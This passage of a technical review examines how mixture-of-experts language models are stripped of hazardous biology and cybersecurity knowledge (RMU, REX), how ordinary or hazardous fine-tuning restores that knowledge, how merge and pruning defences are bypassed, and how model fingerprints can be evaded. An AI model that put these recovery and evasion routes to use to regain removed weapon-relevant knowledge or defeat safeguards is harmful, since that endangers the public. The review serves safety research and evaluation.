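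The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Specialists withheld any that were themselves sensitive from the public set, including 122 biology questions. A small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on those 122 as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the withheld ones. Li and colleagues consider a low score a good sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because making a weapon also takes reasoning that the questions do not test.

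### Unlearning with RMU

Li and colleagues also introduced RMU, the unlearning method that REX uses for its final step. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text produces a meaningless vector at one early layer, while general text produces the same vector as before. If $h(t)$ is that layer's vector for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the vector in the original model, training minimises

$$L=\mathbb E_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{general}}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2 .$$

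The direction $u$ is random but fixed, $c$ sets the length of the meaningless vector, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect general text. The later layers receive a long random vector they cannot process properly. Training changes only three layers, so any knowledge of the subject stored in the other layers remains.

RMU lowered Mixtral 8x7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 74.8 to 34.0 per cent, but its MMLU score only from 68.2 to 67.1. The MMLU losses were mostly in subjects close to the target, such as virology, where the score fell from 50.0 to 34.3. In tests on other models, Li and colleagues failed to recover the knowledge by training simple classifiers on the internal vectors or by searching for a jailbreak. But they conceded that RMU might hide knowledge more than remove it. When they fine-tuned a treated model on hazardous cybersecurity text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They designed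 RMU for hosted models, whose owners can reapply it just before deployment.

### Ordinary fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

An attacker may not even need hazardous text to recover the removed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU to try to remove biology from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 69.6 to 13.6 per cent. (A model can score below chance if it often fails to answer.) They then fine-tuned it on ordinary web pages for 1,000 steps, and accuracy returned to 69.5 per cent, though 100 steps were usually enough. They concluded that unlearning had taught the model to filter its answers and had left the information in the weights. The web pages presumably included some biology, but hardly enough to reteach the subject in 100 steps.

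Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that training on Wikipedia text restored the original WMDP-Bio scores of models treated with RMU and another method. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated Wikipedia passages did not restore the knowledge in models treated with variants of RMU, but a small number of hazardous or closely related passages restored it fully. The Wikipedia results may differ because of the amount of training or the RMU variants used.

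A low score straight after unlearning is also a poor guide to how long the removal will last. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining tended to worsen the most after it. RMU had brought Zephyr-7B's score close to guessing, but retraining raised it by 27.8 points. Not every rebound is evidence of hidden knowledge. Another method had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3 per cent. Retraining raised that to 54.5 per cent and added 16.5 points on the unwanted subject, but much of the gain came from repairing the general damage.

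Routing complicates unlearning in MoE models. *GRIP* (2026) explains that unlearning can change the router so that hazardous questions no longer reach the experts that hold the answers, which lowers the score without erasing anything. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues) found that routing can also make unlearning destroy far more than intended.

### How REX moves knowledge

REX first finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. For biology, the hazardous text consists of research papers, and the general text is a large collection of educational web pages. REX measures how often the router picks each expert on both, then ranks the experts by the difference, to avoid copying experts that the router picks often for all kinds of text. For example, if the router picks expert A for 10 per cent of hazardous tokens and 9 per cent of general ones,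 and expert B for 6 and 2 per cent, expert B ranks higher because its difference is 4 percentage points and expert A's is 1.

In each layer, the researchers copy the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router's matrix. The original experts stay in the model, but the researchers scale down the eight they copied, to half strength in the biology experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens, and setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each of 40 layers, so the copies make up about 3 per cent of the new total.

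Training then lets hazardous text update only the added experts and general text update only the original ones. The router learns from both, while the attention weights and the shared expert stay fixed. The training code also keeps the added experts from processing general text, so the original experts handle it without them. Hazardous text no longer updates the original experts, so they gradually lose their knowledge of it.

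The method depends more on that fading, and on the copying and scaling, than the word "relocating" suggests. In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, the researchers set the added experts' learning rate to zero, so those experts stayed as they were when copied, apart from a little random noise. No knowledge moved into them during training; they kept what had been copied while the rest of the model lost some of it.

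After training, nothing bars the added experts from general text, so the router has to have learned to keep the two kinds apart. Two penalties teach it to do so. The first concerns $z$, the average share of the router's weight that goes to the added experts. With the settings for Qwen3.5 and biology, it is

$$L_{\text{share}}=\begin{cases}6\,\max(0,\;0.75-z)&\text{on hazardous text}\\ \max(0,\;z-0.02)&\text{on general text.}\end{cases}$$

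If the added experts receive half the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 1.5, and it disappears once they receive three-quarters. But an added expert could still be among the eight that process a general token while receiving only a sliver of the weight. The second penalty, which applies only to general text, prevents this:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=30\,\max\bigl(0,\;0.1-(s_8-a)\bigr).$$

Here $s_8$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and $a$ is the highest score among the added ones. If $s_8$ is 1.20 and $a$ is 1.15, the added expert would not be selected, but the penalty is still 1.5 because the two scores are too close. The penalty reaches zero when $a$ falls to 1.10.

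On hazardous biology text, the added experts' share of the weight rose from 17–27 per cent, depending on the model, to 65–76 per cent. On cybersecurity text, it reached only 35–47 per cent. The researchers had about 7 million tokens of hazardous cybersecurity text to train on, compared with roughly 160 million for biology.

Finally, the researchers delete the added experts and their router rows, and apply a light version of RMU to a few early layers to suppress the knowledge that remains. They keep the deleted experts so they can restore them to make a full version for approved users.

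### Results on three models

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, three open-weight MoE models. The table gives percentage scores for the biology experiments, after the RMU cleanup and before any further fine-tuning. The versions with and without the added experts share all their other weights.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | With added experts | Without | MMLU, original | With added experts | Without |
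|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |

On Qwen3.5, deleting the added experts lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by only 2.9. However, the public version scores 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model, because the earlier steps also reduced the score somewhat. RMU alone left Qwen3.5's MMLU score at 82.4 but lowered WMDP-Bio only to 44.1.

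Much of the loss falls on legitimate neighbouring subjects. Biology and health make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline. Qwen3.5's accuracy on them fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, a drop that a medical student would notice.

In the cybersecurity experiments, the public versions also scored close to chance, at 26.3 to 29.4 per cent. The separation was least clean on Gemma 4, where deleting the added experts lowered scores by 9.5 points on both WMDP-Cyber and GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Fine-tuning later restored most of the mathematics performance.

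### What deletion does and what the cleanup does

The 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5 makes deletion look more powerful than it is. The next table follows WMDP-Bio through the procedure.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After REX training, added experts in place | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deleted, then cleaned with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
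| Same cleanup on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |

Deleting the experts lowers the scores by 18.9, 15.1 and 6.0 points. Without the cleanup, the public versions would keep 65 to 84 per cent of the original models' advantage over guessing. The cleanup lowers the scores by another 30 to 37 points. On Intern-S2, it works nearly as well when applied to the original model with no experts deleted.

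The effect of deletion is smaller but real. Deleting the added experts from Intern-S2 lowered WMDP-Bio to 64.3 per cent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9 per cent on average over five attempts. The effect on MMLU was about the same in both cases. The added experts therefore contain something specific to the subject.

It is less clear how much each part of the training contributes. On Intern-S2, gradient masking alone left the score at 68.4 per cent after deletion, only about 4 points above the full method. Leaving out just the two routing penalties gave 70.2 per cent, which is worse than leaving out both the penalties and the bar on general text. These differences are too small to show much about which parts are necessary.

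Jin and colleagues argue that the added experts must store the dangerous knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. But before the cleanup, the model scored 62.9 per cent without them, so most of the knowledge was also available elsewhere. The cleanup changes only three of the 40 layers. The added experts in those layers may simply carry hazardous tokens past the scrambled experts, so that later layers can use the knowledge they still store. Restoring the added experts in those three layers alone would test this explanation, but the researchers do not report this test.

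### Fine-tuning with and without the added experts

Jin and colleagues' main claim is that REX's removal survives later training. They fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, excluding life-science material. For REX, they put the added experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterward. The router is meant to send any text related to the dangerous subject to the added experts, so that whatever the model relearns is stored there and deleted with them.

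They also fine-tuned the public version directly, without restoring the added experts. The table gives WMDP-Bio before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, added experts present during fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| REX, added experts absent during fine-tuning | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |

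The middle row is a clear improvement on RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that rebounds are hard to compare when methods start from different scores. This is largely not a problem for the Gemma 4 comparison, because RMU started with the lower score and ended almost 20 points higher.

Intern-S2 is the weakest case, since it regained 25 points even with the added experts in place. The cleanup may be responsible, because it had lowered the full version's score from 79.4 to 61.9 per cent. Fine-tuning raised that score back to 78.6, probably in part by changing weights that the full and public versions share, which deleting the added experts could not undo.

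Only a developer can follow the procedure in the middle row, because it requires the deleted experts. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a follow-up that builds REX into a new model, uses the same order. Its developer keeps the experts, puts them back for further training and removes them again before deployment. Someone who downloads the public version does not have these experts to absorb what the model relearns.

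The last row is therefore closer to what would happen after release, and it is much less favourable. On Qwen3.5, harmless fine-tuning raised the score from 32.4 to 63.0 per cent, almost the same as after deletion and before the cleanup. Intern-S2 ended at 64.6, compared with 64.3 at that earlier stage. The cleanup had produced most of the initial reduction, but its effect wore off, as RMU's usually does, while the effect of deletion remained. The comparison is not exact, because a real user would probably download the version that the developer had already fine-tuned, and nobody has reported fine-tuning that version again.

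A comparison with models that received the same cleanup without REX shows most clearly how much lasts. After the same fine-tuning, these models scored 78.8, 81.0 and 71.5 per cent, each about 16 points above the last row. That gap is a fair estimate of what moving and deleting the knowledge adds once users start to adapt a public model for harmless purposes.

The removal held up better on cybersecurity. When the added experts were absent during fine-tuning, all three models ended close to 36 per cent, compared with 51 to 59 per cent for the original models after the same fine-tuning. When the added experts were present, the models ended between 27.3 and 34.0 per cent, though the lead over the best rival method on Gemma 4 was only 1.5 points. The researchers do not mention leaving security material out of the fine-tuning data, so this may have been a slightly harder test than the one for biology.

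### Retraining on hazardous text

An outsider who wants the dangerous knowledge back would train the public model on virology papers, not on data without life science. Jin and colleagues report no such test in their main experiments, ablations or appendices, so their results do not show that REX resists a deliberate attempt to undo it.

The available evidence suggests it would partly fail. Fine-tuning on hazardous or related text quickly reverses RMU, and deletion alone left Qwen3.5 at 62.9 per cent, so an attacker could probably reach about that level with little effort. Recovering the original 83.2 per cent might be slower if the model has to relearn knowledge that the deleted experts held. But it might also be fast, because the attention weights and the shared expert learned from the hazardous material during pretraining, and REX's training did not change them.

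A good test would separate knowledge that retraining uncovers from knowledge that it teaches. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers an easy way to do this. It takes models whose accuracy on a set of facts has fallen to zero after unlearning, retrains them on a tenth of those facts and tests them on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy on the rest rose above 60 per cent. Researchers could do the same with REX by retraining the public model on some virology papers and asking it questions that those papers do not answer.

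Researchers could also count the tokens a model needs to recover the removed knowledge, as in the SGTM experiments. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used this measure in *DETER* to test suppression during pretraining. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. No comparable figure exists for REX, and its developers would need one to show that it can replace methods that act during pretraining.

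The choice of comparison methods also limits the claim that REX is the only method whose removal lasts. Jin and colleagues compared it with nine unlearning methods, none designed to withstand retraining, although they cite several that are. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that models with an addition designed to resist retraining regained less knowledge after an attack than otherwise similar models with the same starting score. It is still unknown whether REX would beat such methods or work better in combination with them.

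## Resistance and proof of origin: making reuse hard or traceable

Deleting a module before releasing a model protects only that module. People who receive the remaining weights can still prune, merge or retrain them, and an owner who objects can try to prevent this reuse or detect it. Prevention means building the model so that unauthorised reuse fails, and the protection has to hold against anyone who has the weights for as long as copies exist. Detection makes reuse traceable but doesn't stop it. It only has to produce good evidence, but that evidence comes after the reuse, and the owner still needs a court or a hosting platform to act on it.

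### Entangled experts

Guha Neogi and colleagues pruned Mixtral to a quarter of its experts and recovered most of its accuracy on simple tasks. As a defence against such pruning, they propose entangled experts, which are trained so that deleting any of them removes something every task needs. The developer could penalise differences between the experts' internal vectors, or use a training schedule that sends each subject through overlapping groups of experts. The router's choices should then be more even, so an attacker could no longer use a log of them to identify a few experts worth keeping.

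They describe the aim as "partial redundancy", but redundancy normally helps a model keep working after parts are deleted. Suppose a layer averages the outputs of two experts and should return 6. If both experts return 6, an attacker can delete either one, and the layer still returns 6 when the other gets full weight. If one returns 20 and the other −8, the average is still 6, but deleting an expert leaves 20 or −8. A defence against pruning needs experts like the second pair, whose outputs are correct only when combined. Making experts more alike could make pruning easier.

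Guha Neogi and colleagues report that accuracy fell below 60 per cent after they deleted even a few entangled experts, whereas ordinary Mixtral stayed above 80 per cent with half its experts gone. They call the experiments preliminary and show them in a single figure. They give no training recipe and do not say how much entangling degrades the complete model's performance. They say in one place that fine-tuning fails to restore performance, but in another that it partly closes the gap.

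The defence was not tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could train the whole model further before pruning it, so that small groups of experts learn to work without the rest. The EMO experiments suggest this is feasible. An attacker could also distil the complete model into a small one. Both routes need far more computation than deleting experts, so entangling may still deter people who want to make a copy with little computation.

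### Weights that fail when merged

Other defences target merging by altering a fine-tuned model so that it works normally by itself but fails when someone averages its weights with those of another model fine-tuned from the same base. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) introduced one of the first, PaRaMS, which changes the weights without changing what the model does. This is possible because many sets of weights give the same results.

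Attention, for example, depends on the product of two matrices. If a weight in one is 2 and the matching weight in the other is 3, their product is 6. The owner can secretly multiply the first by 10 and divide the second by 10, which gives 20 and 0.3 with the same product. But if someone then averages these weights with an unprotected sibling model's 2 and 3, they get 11 and 1.65, whose product is 18.15 instead of 6. PaRaMS also shuffles the neurons inside each feed-forward network, which has no effect until someone averages the network with an unshuffled one. *Model Unmerging* (2025) presents MergeLock, which mixes the attention weights more thoroughly.

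*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can undo these changes with only the protected model and the public base model it came from. The attacker doesn't have to know which defence the owner used, or whether there is one. Fine-tuning changes weights very little, so the base model's weights are close to the protected model's weights before they were disguised. The table gives average scores for merged versions of Qwen2-7B on instruction following, school mathematics and programming. MergeBarrier is a related defence that also alters the feed-forward networks.

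| Defence | Merged | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | not needed |
| PaRaMS | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| MergeLock | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 15.8 | 47.1 |

Combining the defences didn't help much. On an image model with all three, the attack raised average accuracy from 4.2 to 60.7 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for an unprotected merge. The defences therefore stop careless merging, but a determined attacker can still get past them.

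Guo and colleagues propose a replacement, ARF, which pushes the attention weights further from the base model during fine-tuning and then disguises them. Against ARF, their attack raised the merged image model's accuracy to only 27.4 per cent, and the protected models lost just 0.7 points when used alone. But they designed both the attack and the defence, and they did not adapt the attack to ARF.

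Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) say in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* that MergeGuard cuts the merged model's accuracy by up to 90 per cent and lowers the protected model's accuracy by less than 1.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues also tested MergeGuard and found that it lowered the accuracy of the protected image models by 2.5 points on average, and by more than 10 on one task. The merged model's accuracy was 34.0 per cent before the attack and 50.6 per cent after it.

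### Adapters that work at only one strength

The disguises above require control of the full weights, so they are a poor fit for adapters shared as separate files. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, tried MergeLock on adapters alone, and average accuracy fell from 88.1 to about 6 per cent before any merging. PaRaMS left the adapters usable but hardly affected merging.

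Their own method, TRAP², relies on the fact that merging usually changes the strength of each adapter. Averaging eight adapters, for example, multiplies each one's changes by 1/8. If $\Delta$ is the adapter's change to the weights and $L(s\Delta)$ is the model's loss when someone multiplies that change by $s$, training minimises

$$J(\Delta)=L(\Delta)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\!\left[\frac{1}{s}\,L(s\Delta)\right].$$

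The first term rewards good performance at full strength. The second rewards bad performance at other strengths, sampled at random during training from a range that excludes values close to 1. The factor $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the developer must tune it for each data set.

On eight image-recognition tasks, protected adapters used alone worked as well as ordinary ones. Jang and colleagues then merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones in 13 ways, choosing the best strength for each. Average accuracy was between 23 and 42 per cent, compared with 48 to 55 per cent when all eight were ordinary. The base model with no adapters scored 42.5 per cent, higher than any merge that included a protected adapter.

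TRAP² also held up fairly well against attackers with suitable training data. The best recovery method reached 49.2 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent when no adapter was protected. Most tests used image models, though Jang and colleagues found a similar collapse with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics.

A protected adapter must still work on its own, so an informed attacker can get around the defence in two ways. They can train a new, unprotected adapter to imitate the protected one's answers, or they can keep several adapters as separate files and load whichever suits each request, without merging them.

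The defence can also harm other people's work. Merging a protected adapter with unprotected ones often damaged the abilities that the unprotected ones contributed, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use this to sabotage merges. They recommend that publishers label protected adapters clearly.

Merge defences offer less protection to experts, because people can move experts without averaging them. Shuffling an expert's neurons doesn't change its output, so the expert still works when someone moves it whole. TNG built its Chimera by moving complete sets of experts, so shuffling would not have stopped it. The experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues all used dense models.

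### Resistance to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to block than merging. A merge is a fixed calculation that the developer can anticipate, whereas training keeps adjusting the weights until the results improve. A developer can try to apply the idea behind TRAP² by simulating an attacker's training steps and penalising weights from which those steps succeed. But this protects only against the attacks the developer simulates, so someone who uses more data, a different learning rate or a different set of trainable weights may still succeed.

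SEAL, which leaves the unwanted capability in the weights, gave little protection once attackers could fine-tune. Filtering the pretraining data resists fine-tuning much better, but only for the subject developers remove. A filtered model is as easy as any other to fine-tune for a different purpose, so filtering does nothing to enforce a licence.

Guha Neogi and colleagues suggest controlling access instead. The owner would offer fine-tuning only through an interface that trains small adapters, keeps the experts frozen, limits the number of requests and logs what customers do. They did not test this. It is a sound approach for a hosted model, but it can't restrict someone who already has the weights.

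### Entangling some experts and isolating others

Entangling experts conflicts with building removable ones. Entangling makes every expert necessary, while GRAM and REX require that the owner can delete some parts without harming the rest. Entangling also hurts licensed users who prune a model to fit their hardware.

An owner might combine the two by entangling the general experts with one another and keeping sensitive knowledge in separate, removable experts. A thief then couldn't extract a small mathematics model from the general experts, but the owner could still remove the virology experts before release. Stealing the virology experts alone would be of little use if they needed all the general experts to work.

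Such a design would be difficult to train because entangling makes experts learn from the same text, while isolation requires keeping sensitive text away from the general experts. The developer would have to apply the entangling penalties only within the general group and use masked gradients at its boundary. If the general experts came to rely on the virology experts, deleting those experts would break the public model.

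Neither Guha Neogi and colleagues nor the GRAM and REX papers tested this combination. GRAM comes closest, because its general part is a dense network with no experts to delete, and its sensitive modules can be removed cleanly. But the GRAM paper did not test whether a thief could shrink the dense part by other means, such as deleting neurons. A proper test of the mixed design would show that deleting the sensitive experts leaves general performance intact, that deleting a few general experts ruins it, and that both results hold after modest retraining.

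### Watermarks and fingerprints from behaviour

An owner can detect reuse of a model with a watermark, which is a mark the owner adds on purpose, or a fingerprint, which is a trait the model already has.

Text-generation software can watermark its output by using a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and making words from one list slightly more likely. If each list holds half the words and a 200-word passage contains 130 from the favoured one, the count is more than four standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that further training or paraphrasing can erase such marks. Someone who runs downloaded weights can also leave out the watermarking software.

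An owner can instead train the model to give a secret response to an unusual prompt, which is technically a harmless backdoor. According to *Model Unmerging*, such responses can survive a merge. They are less reliable after further training, and pruning could delete the experts that produce them.

A model's natural behaviour can also provide evidence of its origin. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* describes a 2024 case in which questions about rare characters from ancient Chinese oracle bones helped link Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting methods, says that fingerprinting revealed that a group of Stanford students had plagiarised MiniCPM.

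Behavioural tests are often the only option when the suspect model is available only as a hosted service. But similar answers don't prove that two models share weights. Models from different developers often give nearly the same answers to open-ended questions, and a distilled model imitates its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* also describes how a dishonest host can fine-tune a weaker model to pass customers' tests for a stronger one.

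### Fingerprints from weights

Comparing the weights directly gives stronger evidence. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) starts with the embedding matrix, which turns each token into its first vector, and calculates the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. If the models share an ancestor, each vector position in one model should still match a single position in the other, even if someone has reordered them. For unrelated models, the rotation should look random.

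The score $c$ measures how closely the rotation matches a simple reordering of the $n$ positions, and it can be at most $n$. The probability of getting such a score by chance is roughly at most

$$p\approx n!\;e^{-c^2/2},$$

where $n!$ accounts for all the reorderings that the test tries. For a model with vectors of 896 numbers, $c$ must exceed about 102 before the result is evidence of anything.

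Zhang and Goldstein tested the method on a model of this size, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They discarded its embeddings, replaced its tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) and trained it further. After 1.64 billion tokens, the score was 94.5, so the test found nothing. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-4750}$. The new embeddings had to fit the old layers, so they gradually took on the old arrangement.

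The method also linked Llama 3.2 1B to the larger model it was pruned from, and a Qwen MoE to the dense model it was built from. It found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Adding random noise to Llama 3.2 3B's embeddings barely changed the result, even when the noise reduced the model's exam scores almost to chance. The tiny probabilities depend on the assumption that unrelated models' embeddings have no systematic alignment, but the gap between related and unrelated models was so wide that the exact threshold hardly mattered.

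A skilled copier may still avoid detection. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that someone could disguise the embeddings with an arbitrary rotation, so a negative result does not rule out copying. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes changes to the weights that evade an earlier fingerprint without affecting the model's output.

An advantage of fingerprinting MoE models by their embeddings or attention is that pruning or reordering the experts changes neither. Reordering the experts doesn't affect the model's answers as long as the router's rows move with them, but a direct comparison of expert 5 in one model with expert 5 in the other would then fail.

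Embeddings and attention weights don't help trace reuse if someone copies only a few experts into another model. *RouteMark* (2025) describes a fingerprint for that case. The owner runs a fixed set of texts covering several tasks through the suspect model and records each expert's average router score for each task and layer. An expert trained on medical text should score highest on medical text, whatever its position in the new model. The method requires access to the router's scores, and training a new router may weaken the pattern.

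The table summarises how each kind of fingerprint or mark should fare. In the Pangu dispute, Yoon and colleagues used the attention measure in the second row.

| Evidence | Experts deleted or reordered | Merged with a sibling | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of embeddings | Unaffected | Shows the family, but not which parent | Survived even a new tokeniser |
| Spread of attention weights | Unaffected | Shows the family at best | Survived in known descendants |
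| Routing pattern | Works for the experts that remain | Designed for this case | May weaken if the router changes |
| Secret responses | Deletion may remove them | Can survive | May disappear |

### Did Pangu Pro MoE come from Qwen?

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI published the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of making the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying a dense model's feed-forward networks to create experts and then training further. Huawei had said that it trained the model from scratch.

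Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer, which gave four series for each model, one number per layer. They rescaled each series to the same mean and spread, then measured the correlation between models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

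The method also found strong similarities in known cases, including an MoE that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Later additions to the project page, preserved in sweetsky123's copy, *LLM-Fingerprint*, report that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also have similar patterns in their normalisation weights and attention biases. The biases are notable because most open models no longer use them, while Qwen models did up to version 2.5. The page also mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and confirmed the accusation, but says nobody could verify them.

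Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, TMTPost reports. Huawei replied that it had used some open-source code and had licensed and labelled it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice is weak evidence that the weights were copied, since a developer can use another company's code to train a model from scratch.

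The fingerprint has its own weaknesses. It reduces billions of weights to a few short series, and any two series that rise steadily with depth correlate strongly. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 20, 30, 50 have a correlation of 0.98. The paper's results show correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models of different sizes. Similar designs and training methods might therefore explain much of a high score.

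Later research has supported this concern. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared HonestAGI scores for pairs of independently trained models with scores for pairs from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially, even around 0.92, close to the score for Pangu and Qwen. The method did give high scores to models that shared a base, so it is better at detecting descendants than at ruling out a shared origin for unrelated models.

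On a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, the same method was 99.6 per cent accurate and caught 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That is a good result for screening, but a search through 1,000 unrelated models would still wrongly flag about ten. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further but does not prove copying.

A test meant to support a charge of copying is more useful if it gives low scores to separately trained models from the same series. *AWM* presents such a fingerprint, intended to survive pruning, upcycling and long further training. *Who Built This Model?* criticizes this fingerprint for not distinguishing same-series pairs from independent ones, but neither kind of pair shares copied weights.

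The origin of Pangu Pro MoE remains disputed. *SoK* says that several studies suggested a link to Qwen2.5, while Zhang and Goldstein list it as being of "unclear origin". Similarities in several kinds of weight make upcycling plausible, but the correlation of 0.927 is much weaker evidence than HonestAGI claimed. Even if Pangu Pro MoE were shown to descend from Qwen2.5, whether the reuse was unauthorised would still depend on Qwen's licence and on whether Huawei had met its attribution terms.

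### What a signed model file proves

Publishers can sign model files to show where they came from. The publisher runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string that changes if anyone alters even a single weight. The publisher then signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the files are the same ones the holder of the private key signed.

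Signing a model's files protects users from a host or an intruder who swaps a file or plants a backdoor after publication. It doesn't protect them from a publisher who put the backdoor there. It also doesn't show what data or earlier models went into the weights. A thief can delete the owner's signature, prune a few experts and sign the result with a new key. Nobody disputed that Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, so a valid signature proving that would not have settled where the weights came from.

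Signatures are more useful when a developer makes them during training. If the developer signs early versions of a model and has an independent service record the dates, it can later show how the weights developed from their random starting values. A reviewer could repeat a short part of the training to check that one version leads to the next. The starting values may help too, because Zhang and Goldstein found that two models trained on different data matched if they had started from the same random weights. A developer accused of copying could therefore reveal its starting weights and let others test whether the finished model descends from them.

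## Access and release: who receives which parts

Fingerprints help an owner trace a model after someone has reused it. The owner can also decide beforehand what each person receives. If the model is hosted, the owner can change that decision for any account at any time, but can't change it once the weights are published.

### What hosts do now

Roland and colleagues list three defences that AI companies already use against misuse. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that block dangerous prompts and answers. They also vet customers and offer some models only to those they approve.

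Refusals and classifiers leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may reach it, and developers have to retune both for every release. Anthropic adds that both are difficult to make robust without degrading performance on harmless requests. Suppose a host receives a million biology questions a month, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier might catch 90 of the dangerous questions but also block 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000 legitimate questions. Making it strict enough to catch 99 might raise that number to 50,000.

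Vetting applies to whole models and whole accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as skilled at building cyberattacks and at first too dangerous for general release. A laboratory approved to use such a model for vaccine research would also get its cyberattack skills. Without approval, the laboratory would have to use a weaker model for everything.

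### Access by module

GRAM would let a host make these decisions separately for each subject. The host would train a single model with a module for each sensitive subject, then switch modules on or off for each account. With three modules, the settings might look like this.

| Account | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Off | Off | Off |
| Vetted vaccine laboratory | On | Off | Off |
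| Vetted security company | Off | On | Off |

When a laboratory with access to the virology module sends a question, the server runs the core of the model and that module. For an ordinary customer, it runs only the core. A jailbreak can extract knowledge from the weights that are running, but it can't make the server run weights that the account's settings exclude. Someone who steals the laboratory's password or an employee who edits the settings could still use the module. Protecting the knowledge would depend largely on passwords, permissions and logs, which companies understand much better than they understand refusals.

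REX would allow the same arrangement for an MoE model, and the host might need only one copy of the weights. In many of their tests, Jin and colleagues kept the added experts but set their router scores to minus infinity, so the router could never pick them. Where they measured both this method and deletion, the results agreed to within one standard error. A host could therefore apply the setting to ordinary accounts and leave it off for approved ones.

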